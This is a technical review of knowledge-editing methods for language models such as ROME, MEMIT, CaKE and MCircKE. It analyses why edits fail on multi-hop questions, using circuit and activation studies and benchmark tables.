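One edit made GPT-2 XL complete "To treat my toothache, I should see a" with "lawyer" instead of "dentist". The model still produced "dentist" when "tooth pain" or "odontalgia" replaced "toothache" in the prompt. The edit was tied to the word "toothache", and the synonyms evidently produced different keys.

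Their larger synonym test changed the form of the object instead. After an edit that changed Anaxagoras's field of work from philosophy to linguistics, the model should also call Anaxagoras a linguist. Here the subject appears in the prompt, so the edit should take effect. A failure would more likely come from the new value, because ROME optimized it to produce the word "linguistics".

Niu and colleagues tested reversed statements by editing GPT-2 XL to give Rome as the capital of Canada. The edited model completed the original prompt with "Rome", but it still continued "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada" and "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy". This is expected from the circuit, because the edit acts at the word "Canada", which is the answer to the reversed prompt and so does not appear in it. The model instead looks up the stored value for the city of Rome, which the ROME editing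 method is meant to leave unchanged.

Any memory indexed by subject would fail at reversal, whatever it stored. The reversal failures therefore don't establish Niu and colleagues' conclusion that MLPs store patterns of token expression rather than knowledge.

Shared components don't make an edit work in reverse either. *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* compared an unedited model's circuits for the two directions of a relation linking superheroes to people. The circuits shared about 70% of their nodes, and their mover heads were identical. But a mover head reads whatever vector is at the subject's position, and an edit to "Canada" leaves the vector at "Rome" largely unchanged. Circuit overlap is therefore a poor predictor of whether an edit will carry over.

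### How a model answers a chained question

In a chained question, the model has to work out the subject of the second fact for itself. An example is "The official currency of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located is". The bridge entity is France. In *CaKE*, Yao and colleagues describe how models answer such questions:

1. In the early layers, the model forms the bridge entity at the last token of the first hop, here "located".
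2. In the middle layers, the bridge entity and the second relation, "official currency", move to the final token, "is".
3. In the later layers, the model combines the two at the final token and produces the answer.

They tested this by replacing the representation of the bridge entity at the final token. If China replaces France, for instance, the answer should become "renminbi". This worked in 85.4% of cases in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct and 97.3% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the relation, for example "official currency" with "capital", worked in only 56.2% and 55.4% of cases. The models use the bridge entity at the final token. The relation may be less fully represented there, or harder to replace cleanly.

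To find out when each piece of information appears, Yao and colleagues used Patchscopes, a method that copies a vector into an unrelated prompt and has the model describe it. They used only pairs of facts that the model could recall separately, and sorted the chained questions into three groups. The model answered the "correct" group. It failed the "inconsistent" group but could answer other questions that reached the same bridge entity by a different route. It failed the "incorrect" group by every route. The table gives the share of questions in which they detected the information, followed by the average layer where it first appeared:

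| Information and position | LLaMA3, correct | LLaMA3, inconsistent | LLaMA3, incorrect | Qwen2.5, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity, end of first hop | 63%, layer 6.3 | 75%, layer 6.0 | 49%, layer 8.2 | 71%, layer 4.3 |
| Bridge entity, final token | 68%, layer 13.2 | 60%, layer 9.8 | 18%, layer 21.1 | 53%, layer 7.9 |
| Second relation, final token | 67%, layer 14.0 | 49%, layer 13.8 | 28%, layer 13.7 | 76%, layer 8.1 |
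| Answer, final token | 57%, layer 18.8 | 23%, layer 20.7 | 18%, layer 18.0 | 71%, layer 16.4 |

When the models answer correctly, the information appears in the expected order. However, the method found the answer in only 57% of the questions that LLaMA3 got right, so failing to detect something doesn't prove that it is absent.

*Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports the same order in GPT-J, using the logit lens. At the final token, the bridge entity peaked in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. Suppressing the bridge entity at that token in layers 17 to 19 made the correct answer less likely, but suppressing an unrelated token had no significant effect. In GPT-2 Large, Zhao and colleagues found that attention heads that mainly affect the bridge entity tend to come before those that mainly affect the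 final answer.

How the model gets from the bridge entity to the answer is less certain. Zhang and colleagues conclude that MLPs in about layers 17 to 21 look up the answer at the final token. They tested this by removing the bridge entity from an MLP's output and measuring the answer's probability in that same output. But "France" and "French" probably have similar directions in the output matrix, so removing one could weaken the other even if the MLP had looked nothing up.

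In *ACE*, Yang, Fan and colleagues (2025) propose a similar account at the level of single MLP neurons, in which the bridge entity acts through "query neurons" that activate "value neurons" in later layers, and these favour the answer. In GPT-J and Qwen3-8B, they switched off the 1% of neurons that mattered most for certain kinds of fact, such as capitals and languages. Accuracy on related questions fell by over 90%, compared with less than 10% for random neurons. This shows that a small group of neurons is important for such facts, but not that the bridge entity activates them.

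A model may use partly different components to recall a fact when that fact comes second in a chain. Yao and colleagues found in 2024 that, in unedited models, the circuit for the whole question contained 70% of the nodes but only 45% of the edges from the circuit for the second fact. Zhao and colleagues compared a direct question about the language associated with the game studio Crytek with a chained question that required the model to first identify Crytek from the game *Crysis 2*. The components active only for the chained question were mostly in the middle and late layers, beyond the layers that ROME and MEMIT usually edit.

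Models can also skip the bridge entity. GPT-2 and TinyLLaMA still answered some chained questions correctly after Yao and colleagues deleted the words that described the first relation. If a model associates the Eiffel Tower directly with the euro, an edit to the tower's location won't change its answer about the currency. *CaKE* tested this on questions that allowed such shortcuts. After AlphaEdit changed the first fact in LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the model gave the updated final answer about 65% of the time, so it evidently used the bridge entity in most cases.

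### Why an early edit misses the bridge entity

In the gate notation of *CaKE*, the output of an edited MLP is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = Wx + G(x)\,\delta(x)$$

where G(x) is the gate, equal to 1 for the edited subject and 0 otherwise, and δ(x) is the change that the edit makes to the output. ROME's real gate isn't limited to these two values, but the simple version is enough to explain the timing.

Take the earlier question about the official language of the country where Victor Hugo was born, with a ROME edit to France's language in layer 5 of LLaMA3. Going by the average layers in the table, the model processes the question roughly like this:

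1. In layer 5, the edited matrix processes every word of the prompt. None of the vectors represents France yet, so the gate stays closed.
2. In about layer 6, France appears at the word "born".
3. In about layer 13, France appears at the final token.
4. In about layer 19, the answer appears there. It comes from layers that the edit did not change, so it is "French".

The model never returns to layer 5, so the edit cannot take effect. These layer numbers are averages, and the timing varies between questions. In Qwen2.5, the bridge entity appears at layer 4.3 on average, slightly before an edit in layer 5. The edit might sometimes take effect there, but only if the vector at "born" produces nearly the same key as the word "France".

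Edits to late layers have the opposite problem. If the edit changes Hugo's country of birth, the model may already have moved the old country to the final token before it reaches the edited layer.

Two studies compared chained questions in which the edited fact came first with those in which it came second. ROME and PMET edit early or middle layers, whereas WISE edits a late one:

| Study | Method and model | Edited fact first | Edited fact second |
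|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues (*CaKE*) | ROME, LLaMA3-8B | 16.7% | 7.8% |
| | ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.6% | 8.3% |
| | WISE, LLaMA3-8B | 49.9% | 67.4% |
| | WISE, Qwen2.5-7B | 8.3% | 33.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | PMET, GPT-J, full questions | 64.3% | 2.9% |
| | PMET, GPT-J, sentences to complete | 43.4% | 4.6% |

Every row goes in the predicted direction, although ROME's difference in Qwen2.5 is small. The methods differ in more than the layer they edit, however. He and colleagues provide a cleaner test, because they used ROME in GPT-J throughout and changed only the layer. They edited the first fact of 240 two-step questions and the second fact of 359 others, and prompted the model to answer without writing out its reasoning:

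| Edited layer | Edited fact first: direct question | Edited fact first: chained question | Edited fact second: direct question | Edited fact second: chained question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 92.5% | 28.3% | 79.7% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 89.6% | 22.5% | 72.1% | 6.7% |
| 15 | 72.5% | 14.2% | 52.6% | 8.9% |
| 20 | 31.7% | 3.3% | 28.1% | 10.0% |

When the edited fact came second, edits at later layers did better on chained questions even though they did worse on direct ones. Dividing the chained score by the direct score adjusts for the weaker edits. This ratio rose from 5% at layer 5 to 36% at layer 20, but when the edited fact came first, it fell from 31% to 10%.

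These figures fit well with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the bridge entity peaks at GPT-J's final token in layers 15 to 17. An edit at layer 20 comes after those layers, and an MLP processes every position, so the edited matrix can respond to the bridge entity at the final token. It often doesn't, probably because the key there differs from the one ROME recorded at the subject's name.

### The gap on MQuAKE, before and after editing

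MQuAKE is a benchmark of questions that chain two to four facts, at least one of which has been edited. The *CaKE* study measured how often models answered the individual steps correctly and how often they answered the whole question:

| | LLaMA3-8B, single steps | LLaMA3-8B, whole question | Qwen2.5-7B, single steps | Qwen2.5-7B, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 79.0% | 27.0% | 73.4% | 40.7% |
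| ROME | 86.8% | 17.6% | 75.4% | 10.7% |
| MEMIT | 76.3% | 11.5% | 82.6% | 11.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 66.1% | 10.1% | 73.8% | 12.6% |

If a model got each step right 86.8% of the time and the steps were independent, it would correctly answer about 75% of two-step questions and 57% of four-step ones. After ROME edits, LLaMA3 answered only 17.6% of multi-step questions correctly. Zhao and colleagues found a similar gap in GPT-2 XL, where accuracy after ROME edits was 61.5% on direct questions and 12.5% on chained ones.

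Editing accounts for only part of this gap. In LLaMA3, accuracy was already 52 points higher on single steps than on whole questions before editing, and the difference grew to 69 points with ROME. In Qwen2.5, it grew from 33 points to 65. A larger model does not close the gap either, since the unedited LLaMA3-70B answered 75.6% of the steps but only 34.7% of the whole questions.

The groups in the Patchscopes table suggest why unedited models fail. For "incorrect" questions, the bridge entity seldom reached the final token in LLaMA3, and when it did, it arrived around layer 21 on average, probably too late to be useful. For "inconsistent" questions, it usually arrived in time, but the answer still seldom appeared. Yao and colleagues suspect that the signal was too weak to trigger the second step.

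They tested this with two kinds of patch. The first copied the bridge entity from the end of the first hop to the final token, and usually worked better for "incorrect" questions. The second copied a vector from a later layer back into an earlier one at the same position, giving the model more layers to process it, and worked better for "inconsistent" questions. The difference supports their explanation, although the extra processing could help for reasons other than a stronger signal.

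The subject of the first fact can also lead a model to the wrong answer. When asked for the country of *Hamlet*'s creator, one model favoured "England" in about layer 27 but finally answered "Denmark", where the play is set.

### Too late, too strong or too weak

After an edit, the model can answer a chained question wrongly because the edit never takes effect, because the new object replaces the final answer, or because the new object is too weak to trigger the next step. The wrong answer often suggests the cause.

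Zhang and colleagues found that editing GPT-J with PMET barely changed its answers to 786 MQuAKE questions where the edited fact came late in the chain. The model gave the old answer to 41.9% of them, compared with 44.3% before editing, and the new answer to 6.5%, compared with 7.0%. This is what we would expect if the edit never took effect on these questions. Where the edited fact came early, the share of old answers fell from 38.4% to 23.6% and the share of new answers rose from 6.0% to 12.1%.

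Writing out the intermediate steps should help, because the bridge entity's name then appears in the text and passes through the edited layer. With a prompt that encouraged this, GPT-J gave the new answer 11.9% of the time, up from 6.5%, for edits to facts late in the chain. It still gave the old answer 43.2% of the time. GPT-J is weak by current standards and may not have written useful steps.

An edit can instead be so strong that the model answers with the new object even when asked for a fact about that object. Yao and colleagues (2024) changed the home country of the designer Thierry Mugler from France to China. When they asked for the capital or the currency of Mugler's home country, the model answered "China" to both. Before the edit, a mover head in the circuit had extracted the answer to the second step. Afterwards, the same head extracted "China" whichever of the two questions was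 asked.

He and colleagues measured how common this is by removing the first-hop answer from the model's output and checking whether the right final answer then ranked first. This raised the number of correct answers from 121 to 125 in unedited GPT-J, and from 85 to 121 after ROME edits at layer 5. The new object thus blocked about 30% of the correct answers that the edited model could otherwise have given. It blocked 39% at layer 10 but only 7% at layer 20, since edits that late rarely led to the right final answer at all.

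In the blocked cases, the edited fact seems to both pass through the circuit and bypass it. The model must have used the new object as a bridge entity, because otherwise the correct final answer would not have ranked just below that object. But the new object also reached the output directly and outscored the correct answer.

A weak bridge entity is harder to detect from the answer alone. The *CaKE* study edited the baseball player Eddie Mathews's citizenship from the United States to the United Kingdom and asked for the capital of Mathews's country. The model answered "Moscow" after a MEMIT edit and "Birmingham" after an AlphaEdit edit. Neither is the old answer or the new country. A model trained to use the new fact in chained questions answered "London". At the final token, the logits of the bridge entity and the second relation were well below that model's in both the MEMIT and AlphaEdit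 models. This is a single case, and low logits are only indirect evidence that the signal was too weak.

An edit can be too strong in one question and too weak in another, probably because ROME optimises the value to make the model output the word "China", not to carry the information that later layers use to find China's currency. The value can therefore make the word a very likely output without representing the country well.

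Researchers could test this with the question about Mugler's currency. In the edited model, they could replace the final token's vector in the middle layers with one from the same question about someone the model already identifies as Chinese. If the answer changed from "China" to "renminbi", the second step would still work, and the edit would have supplied a poor bridge entity. If the model still answered "China", later heads would probably be reading the new object directly from Mugler's name.

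## Editing methods built around the circuit

Many edited models can output a new fact but can't use it to answer a chained question. One explanation is that ROME and MEMIT don't change the attention heads and later MLPs that route the fact to where it is needed. If this is right, changing those components should help. Several recent methods do so, and their results can test the explanation.

### Training on tasks that use the new fact

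CaKE, the method Yao and colleagues propose in the paper of that name, uses training data that requires the model to apply the edited fact at different steps of its reasoning. Suppose an edit changes a person's citizenship from Switzerland to Japan. The data includes plain statements of the new fact and two kinds of task. In one, the person wears green while two other people wear red and blue, and the model has to give the citizenship of the person in green. The model must work out who is in green before it can use the edited fact. In the other task, a book discusses Japan on page 6 and China on page 72, and the model has to name the page that covers the person's country. This time it must use the edited fact first, then find the page. Yao and colleagues used arbitrary details like colours and page numbers so that the training data would not give away the answers to the test questions.

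CaKE trains on this data with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each chosen weight matrix W and learns a small correction to it:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

The matrix B has r columns, A has r rows, and α is a constant. With CaKE's rank of 8, B and A have 65,536 entries in total for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, or 0.4% of the original number. The training covers all layers and, unlike ROME, doesn't tie the change to a stored key. Late layers can therefore learn the new fact too, which should help when the fact's subject appears only partway through the computation.

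Yao and colleagues compared CaKE with LoRA trained only on the bare fact, using the MQuAKE benchmark:

| Model | LoRA, single steps | LoRA, whole question | CaKE, single steps | CaKE, whole question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-8B | 66.0% | 27.6% | 90.6% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.1% | 24.9% | 90.6% | 61.4% |
| LLaMA3-70B | 93.1% | 53.2% | 93.5% | 65.4% |

CaKE did far better than ROME and MEMIT, which scored below 20% on whole questions in the two smaller models. Its lead over LoRA in Qwen2.5 is less impressive than it looks, because plain LoRA got only 35.1% of the single steps right and so could hardly have done well on whole questions. In LLaMA3-70B, where both methods handled single steps about equally well, CaKE's lead on whole questions shrank to 12 points.

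### When the new object is only a bridge

Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, used a stronger baseline with the same LoRA settings as CaKE, trained on the edited fact and six paraphrases of it but no chained tasks. Shi also looked separately at bridge questions, where an unedited fact follows the edited one, such as who is head of state of the person's new country. The new object is never the answer to these questions.

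The table shows accuracy on a standard set of two-hop questions and on 213 bridge questions. AlphaEdit serves as the example of a method that edits early MLPs. LEGIBLE is Shi's method, explained below.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B: two-hop | Qwen2.5-7B: bridge | Llama-3-8B: two-hop | Llama-3-8B: bridge | Qwen3-8B: two-hop | Qwen3-8B: bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited, original facts | – | 54% | – | 51% | – | 52% |
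| LoRA with paraphrases | 71% | 30% | 68% | 30% | 67% | 30% |
| CaKE | 75% | 27% | 75% | 34% | 73% | 31% |
| AlphaEdit | 19% | 53% | 10% | 46% | 14% | 48% |
| LEGIBLE | 83% | 71% | 83% | 62% | 79% | 63% |

With paraphrases alone, LoRA came within four to seven points of CaKE on the standard questions and roughly matched it on bridge questions. The standard set favours both methods because the answer to most of its questions is an object that the model has just been trained to output, as in 241 of the 300 cases for Qwen2.5. LoRA with paraphrases answered 81% to 89% of such questions correctly.

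CaKE's page-number task uses the new object as a bridge, so it is surprising that the task doesn't help on bridge questions. One possible reason is that the prompt names Japan, so the model can find the right page by matching the name, without recalling anything else about Japan.

AlphaEdit shows the opposite pattern. It did poorly on the standard set. It also scored only 6% to 12% when the edited fact came second, as expected of an edit that takes effect at the subject's name. But on bridge questions it was nearly as accurate as the unedited model was with its original facts, so an edit to early MLPs can give later layers a usable bridge entity without changing any attention weights. This result may depend heavily on the method and its settings, since the *CaKE* study found much lower scores for ROME when the edited fact came first.

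Shi then tested whether the later steps still work after fine-tuning. In the edited model, Shi replaced the vector at the end of the phrase that describes the bridge, such as "the country of citizenship of" followed by the person's name. The replacement was the unedited model's vector for the new country, such as "Japan" in the sentence "This is about Japan". In Qwen2.5, this raised accuracy on bridge questions from 21% to 28%, depending on the training method, to about 55%. In the other two models, accuracy reached 35% to 51%. When Shi inserted the old country or an unrelated one instead, accuracy was at most 20%.

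This is close to the test suggested earlier for the question about Thierry Mugler's currency, and it suggests that the edit often supplies a poor bridge entity. Fine-tuning may also have damaged some of the processing in the second step, since the same replacement gave 68% in the unedited Qwen2.5 model.

LEGIBLE trains the model to produce a better bridge. It adds two terms to the ordinary language-modelling loss:

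$$L = L_{LM} + w\left(\frac{\|h_t(d(s)) - e_t(o^*)\|^2}{\|e_t(o^*)\|^2} + L_{keep}\right)$$

Here h_t(d(s)) is the edited model's vector at layer t for a description of the bridge, and e_t(o\*) is the unedited model's vector for the new object at the same layer. The weight w was 3. L_keep penalises changes to the vectors for other subjects of the same relation.

LEGIBLE trains the same LoRA weights on the same paraphrases as the baseline, so its advantage comes from the added terms, not from extra weights or chained questions. When Shi replaced the target e_t(o\*) with the direction that makes the model output the object's name, accuracy on bridge questions fell to 22% or 23%. LEGIBLE's training descriptions appeared word for word in about a quarter of the test questions, but the method did almost as well on the rest.

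These results are evidence against the idea that edits fail mainly because the routing components need retraining. They also leave it unclear whether CaKE changes those components at all. Yao and colleagues write in their appendix that the LoRA corrections are in the MLPs, whereas Shi describes the official setup as covering attention as well.

Training every layer has side effects that broad benchmarks can miss. Yao and colleagues found that CaKE barely changed Qwen2.5's score on MMLU, a general knowledge test (71.8% before and after). But Shi tested Qwen2.5 on facts it knew before editing that had the same relation as an edited fact but a different subject. The model still knew only 39% of them after CaKE, compared with 98% after AlphaEdit.

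### Training only the circuit

Zhao and colleagues tested the routing explanation more directly with MCircKE, a method that limits which weights an edit can change. For each edit, it uses EAP-IG to find the circuit for a chain of the original facts, such as the one about the head of state of Fernando Santos's country. It then trains rank-32 LoRA corrections only for the weight matrices in that circuit. The training text contains the edited fact but no chained questions.

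To find which heads such a circuit needs, Zhao and colleagues ran unedited GPT-2 Large on normal and corrupted prompts for 100 chains, then restored one head's normal output at a time in the corrupted run. As in causal tracing, they measured the share of the difference between the two runs that each restoration recovered, but their metric was the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the corrupted prompt's answer. They calculated this effect separately for the bridge entity and the final answer.

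Of the model's 720 heads, 54 recovered at least 1% of the difference for the bridge entity or the final answer. Fourteen had more than twice as much effect on the bridge entity as on the final answer, nine showed the reverse, and the other 31 affected both. The median layer was 23 for the bridge heads and 31 for the final-answer heads. A gap this large would be unlikely if the labels had nothing to do with depth (p = 0.016), but most of the 54 heads don't fall into either group.

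The labels also depend on two different prompts. Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on the bridge entity with a direct question whose answer is "Portugal", and the effect on the final answer with the full chained question. A bridge head therefore helps the model output "Portugal" when asked directly, but it may not carry Portugal to the second step of a chained question.

The most important experiment compares different sets of trainable weights, using 1,000 MQuAKE cases in GPT-2 Large:

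| Trainable part | Direct questions | Chained questions |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 73.2% | 67.7% |
| Whole model | 61.4% | 39.3% |
| MLPs only | 58.9% | 26.0% |
| Random edges, same number as circuit | 26.4% | 15.1% |

Training attention as well as the MLPs left direct accuracy nearly the same but raised chained accuracy by 13 points, which is the best evidence here that attention matters. Training only the circuit did better still, and its lead over training the whole model can't come from having more trainable weights, because it has fewer.

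The random edges are a weaker control. With them, the model failed to learn most of the edited facts, so its poor results on chains are weak evidence about routing. The failure is also puzzling. Zhao and colleagues normally keep 4,000 edges in GPT-2 Large, and that many random edges would probably touch most of the model's attention heads and MLPs, so the results should be closer to those for the whole model. The result also contrasts with Chen and colleagues' finding that, on arithmetic, training random components worked as well as training the original circuit.

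Zhao and colleagues could also help isolate the routing effect by training only the circuit's attention heads, or only its MLPs, or by using a circuit from a chain that ends in a different relation. At present, the method finds its circuit on the original version of the chain it is later tested on, so the test question influences which weights can change, even though the model never trains on it. But a developer who corrects someone's citizenship usually won't know whether users will ask about the country's head of state, its currency or its language.

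Circuit size affected direct and chained questions differently. With only 100 to 300 edges, accuracy was still about 62% on direct questions but about 25% on four-step questions. Results levelled off beyond 2,000 edges. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning with a fact takes many more connections than the few needed to recall it. However, adding edges also adds trainable weights, and longer chains may simply need more trainable weights.

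Zhao and colleagues also tracked the new bridge entity with the logit lens. After edits to the first fact in a chain, its median rank at the final layer improved from 1,072 to 34. They see this as a sign that the edited model uses the new fact as an intermediate step. But at the final layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual output scores, so the change shows only that the model has become more likely to say the bridge entity. ROME-edited models sometimes became so likely to say the new object that it displaced the correct final answer. A better test would be to look for the bridge entity in the middle layers, where the second step reads it, and check whether replacing it changes the answer.

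### How far the circuit results generalise

Across MQuAKE questions with two to four steps, MCircKE outperformed CaKE in all four models Zhao and colleagues tested:

| Model | LoRA | ROME | CaKE | MCircKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 24.1% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 50.4% |
| GPT-2 XL | 25.6% | 12.5% | 40.5% | 49.0% |
| GPT-J | 9.8% | 23.2% | 56.3% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 39.0% | 35.4% | 46.2% |

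ROME beat CaKE on Qwen2.5 here, but in earlier tests by Yao and colleagues, which used the same dataset and the instruction-tuned version of the model, CaKE scored 63% and ROME 9%. Differences this large must come from the models' versions, the prompts or the training settings, so a method's ranking in one study is a poor guide to its ranking in another.

In GPT-2 Large, most of MCircKE's lead over CaKE came from two-step questions, where it scored 67.9% to CaKE's 37.0%. On four-step questions the two were almost level, at 41.5% and 40.4%. Zhao and colleagues don't separate questions that end in the new object from bridge questions. If their two-step questions are like Shi's, about four fifths end in the new object, and a model could get many of those right just by naming it.

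Extra multi-hop training data does not explain MCircKE's results. When Zhao and colleagues added CaKE's multi-hop training data to MCircKE, overall accuracy fell from 50.4% to 47.3% in GPT-2 Large and stayed about the same in GPT-2 XL. In GPT-2 Large, accuracy rose on four-step questions but fell on two-step ones.

Another method, ACE, improves chained answers by changing only MLPs, leaving attention weights untouched. Yang and colleagues use multi-hop prompts to find the layers containing what they call query and value neurons, then edit both sets. ACE exceeded PMET's multi-hop accuracy by 9.44% in GPT-J and 37.46% in Qwen3-8B. Leaving the query layers unedited reduced performance by 16.51%, and leaving the value layers unedited reduced it by 40.45%. The gains may come partly from the multi-hop prompts or from editing more layers.

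The evidence that attention needs retraining comes mainly from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters. Zhao and colleagues did not repeat their comparison of which parts to train in Qwen2.5. They also tested only one edit at a time, and note that many facts might compete for the same routing heads.

### Steering the final token

Cao and colleagues designed a method called MEGA, which changes the model's activations while it runs and leaves the weights alone. It acts on the middle and late attention layers because they had found that those layers supply most of the added support for a new object.

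MEGA collects activations at the last token from one set of prompts that represents the old behaviour and another that represents the new. It reduces them to 512 dimensions and fits a linear map from the first set to the second, of the form

$$m(h) = Ah + b$$

When a new prompt arrives, a separate detector decides whether it concerns the edited fact. If so, MEGA applies the map in the chosen layers. Cao and colleagues tried this on different components and ranges of layers in GPT-2 XL, using 120 CounterFact edits:

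| What MEGA steers | Layers 0–25 | Layers 15–40 | Layers 31–47 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention outputs | 18% | 98% | 23% |
| MLP outputs | 1% | 3% | 2% |
| Residual stream after attention | 22% | 99% | 100% |

The comparison between attention outputs and MLP outputs is the most informative. Steering the residual stream also changes everything that earlier MLPs wrote to it, so its success is weak evidence about attention. Steering only attention outputs worked almost as well in layers 15 to 40, but it failed in the last 17 layers and when Cao and colleagues steered a single layer. The new object evidently depends on several attention layers in the middle of the model. Results were similar in layers 13 to 31 of LLaMA2-7B, with a success rate of 94% for attention outputs and 0% for MLP outputs.

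MLP steering and ROME act at different points in the computation, which could explain why steering failed while ROME, which changes an MLP in GPT-2 XL, succeeded on all 120 of the same edits. ROME's change takes effect at the subject, "France", before attention has moved the information to the end of the prompt. MEGA learns its map from activations at the prompt's last token, where attention delivers that information and the MLPs add little. Fitting the same kind of map at the subject's last token would test this explanation directly.

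MEGA shows that changing attention outputs is enough to produce a new answer, but it doesn't show that ROME's edits work the same way. The near-zero result for MLPs may be partly due to the linear map, which might not capture how MLP outputs differ between the two sets of prompts.

MEGA's results on chained questions resemble Shi's. When the edited fact came second, so that the new object was the answer, MEGA scored 45% in GPT-2 XL and 25% in LLaMA2-7B, whereas ROME had almost always failed. When the edited fact came first, MEGA scored 28% in GPT-2 XL, a little better than ROME, and 7% in LLaMA2-7B, which was worse than ROME. Steering towards the new object helps when the question asks for that object, but does much less to help the model recall something else about it. For these tests, Cao and colleagues also fitted the maps on prompts about each edit's logical implications, which gave MEGA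 information that ROME lacked.

### Interference between overlapping circuits

Zhao and colleagues compared 200 circuits from GPT-2 Large and found that they overlapped much more than random sets of components of the same size. They suggest reusing parts of these circuits to save computation. But if edits work through shared heads and MLPs, changing the circuit for one fact may disturb other facts, including ones already edited.

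Lei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reforming the Mechanism*, studied such interference, though for patterns of logical reasoning and not for facts. One pattern, for example, is to infer from "A or B implies C" and "C is false" that B is false. They traced a circuit for each pattern in Qwen2.5-3B with edge attribution patching and measured the distance between circuits in three ways. One was a weighted version of the Jaccard measure:

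$$d(i,j) = 1 - \frac{\sum_e \min\big(w_i(e), w_j(e)\big)}{\sum_e \max\big(w_i(e), w_j(e)\big)}$$

The weight w_i(e) is the importance of edge e to pattern i. The distance between two circuits is 0 if their weights match on every edge and 1 if they have no edges in common.

Lei and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on one pattern and recorded how much its accuracy on another pattern changed, in either direction. The closer two circuits were, the more training on one pattern affected accuracy on the other. This held for all three distance measures and across different random seeds. They call this the "Circuit-Interference Law" and describe interference as proportional to overlap, but the negative correlation they found between distance and interference doesn't establish proportionality.

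They also tried to change the interference by reshaping the circuits before editing, using extra training that makes circuits for examples of the same pattern more alike and circuits for different patterns more distinct. They then applied an ordinary LoRA edit. On the easiest problems, the extra training raised accuracy on new examples of the edited pattern from 63.8% with LoRA alone to 74.1%, and accuracy on the test for preserving other patterns from 84.9% to 94.3%. On the hardest problems, the gains were only 4.9 and 2.1 points.

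This intervention is better evidence than the correlation, but the reshaping also made the model slightly more accurate before any edit. Some of the improvement may therefore come from extra training on logic problems rather than from the distance between circuits.

Whether a ROME edit to a fact affects another question depends mainly on the stored key, not on which heads the two questions share. For locate-then-edit methods, similarity between keys may therefore predict interference better than distance between circuits. Circuit distance seems more relevant to CaKE and MCircKE, whose LoRA corrections have no stored key to limit when they take effect.
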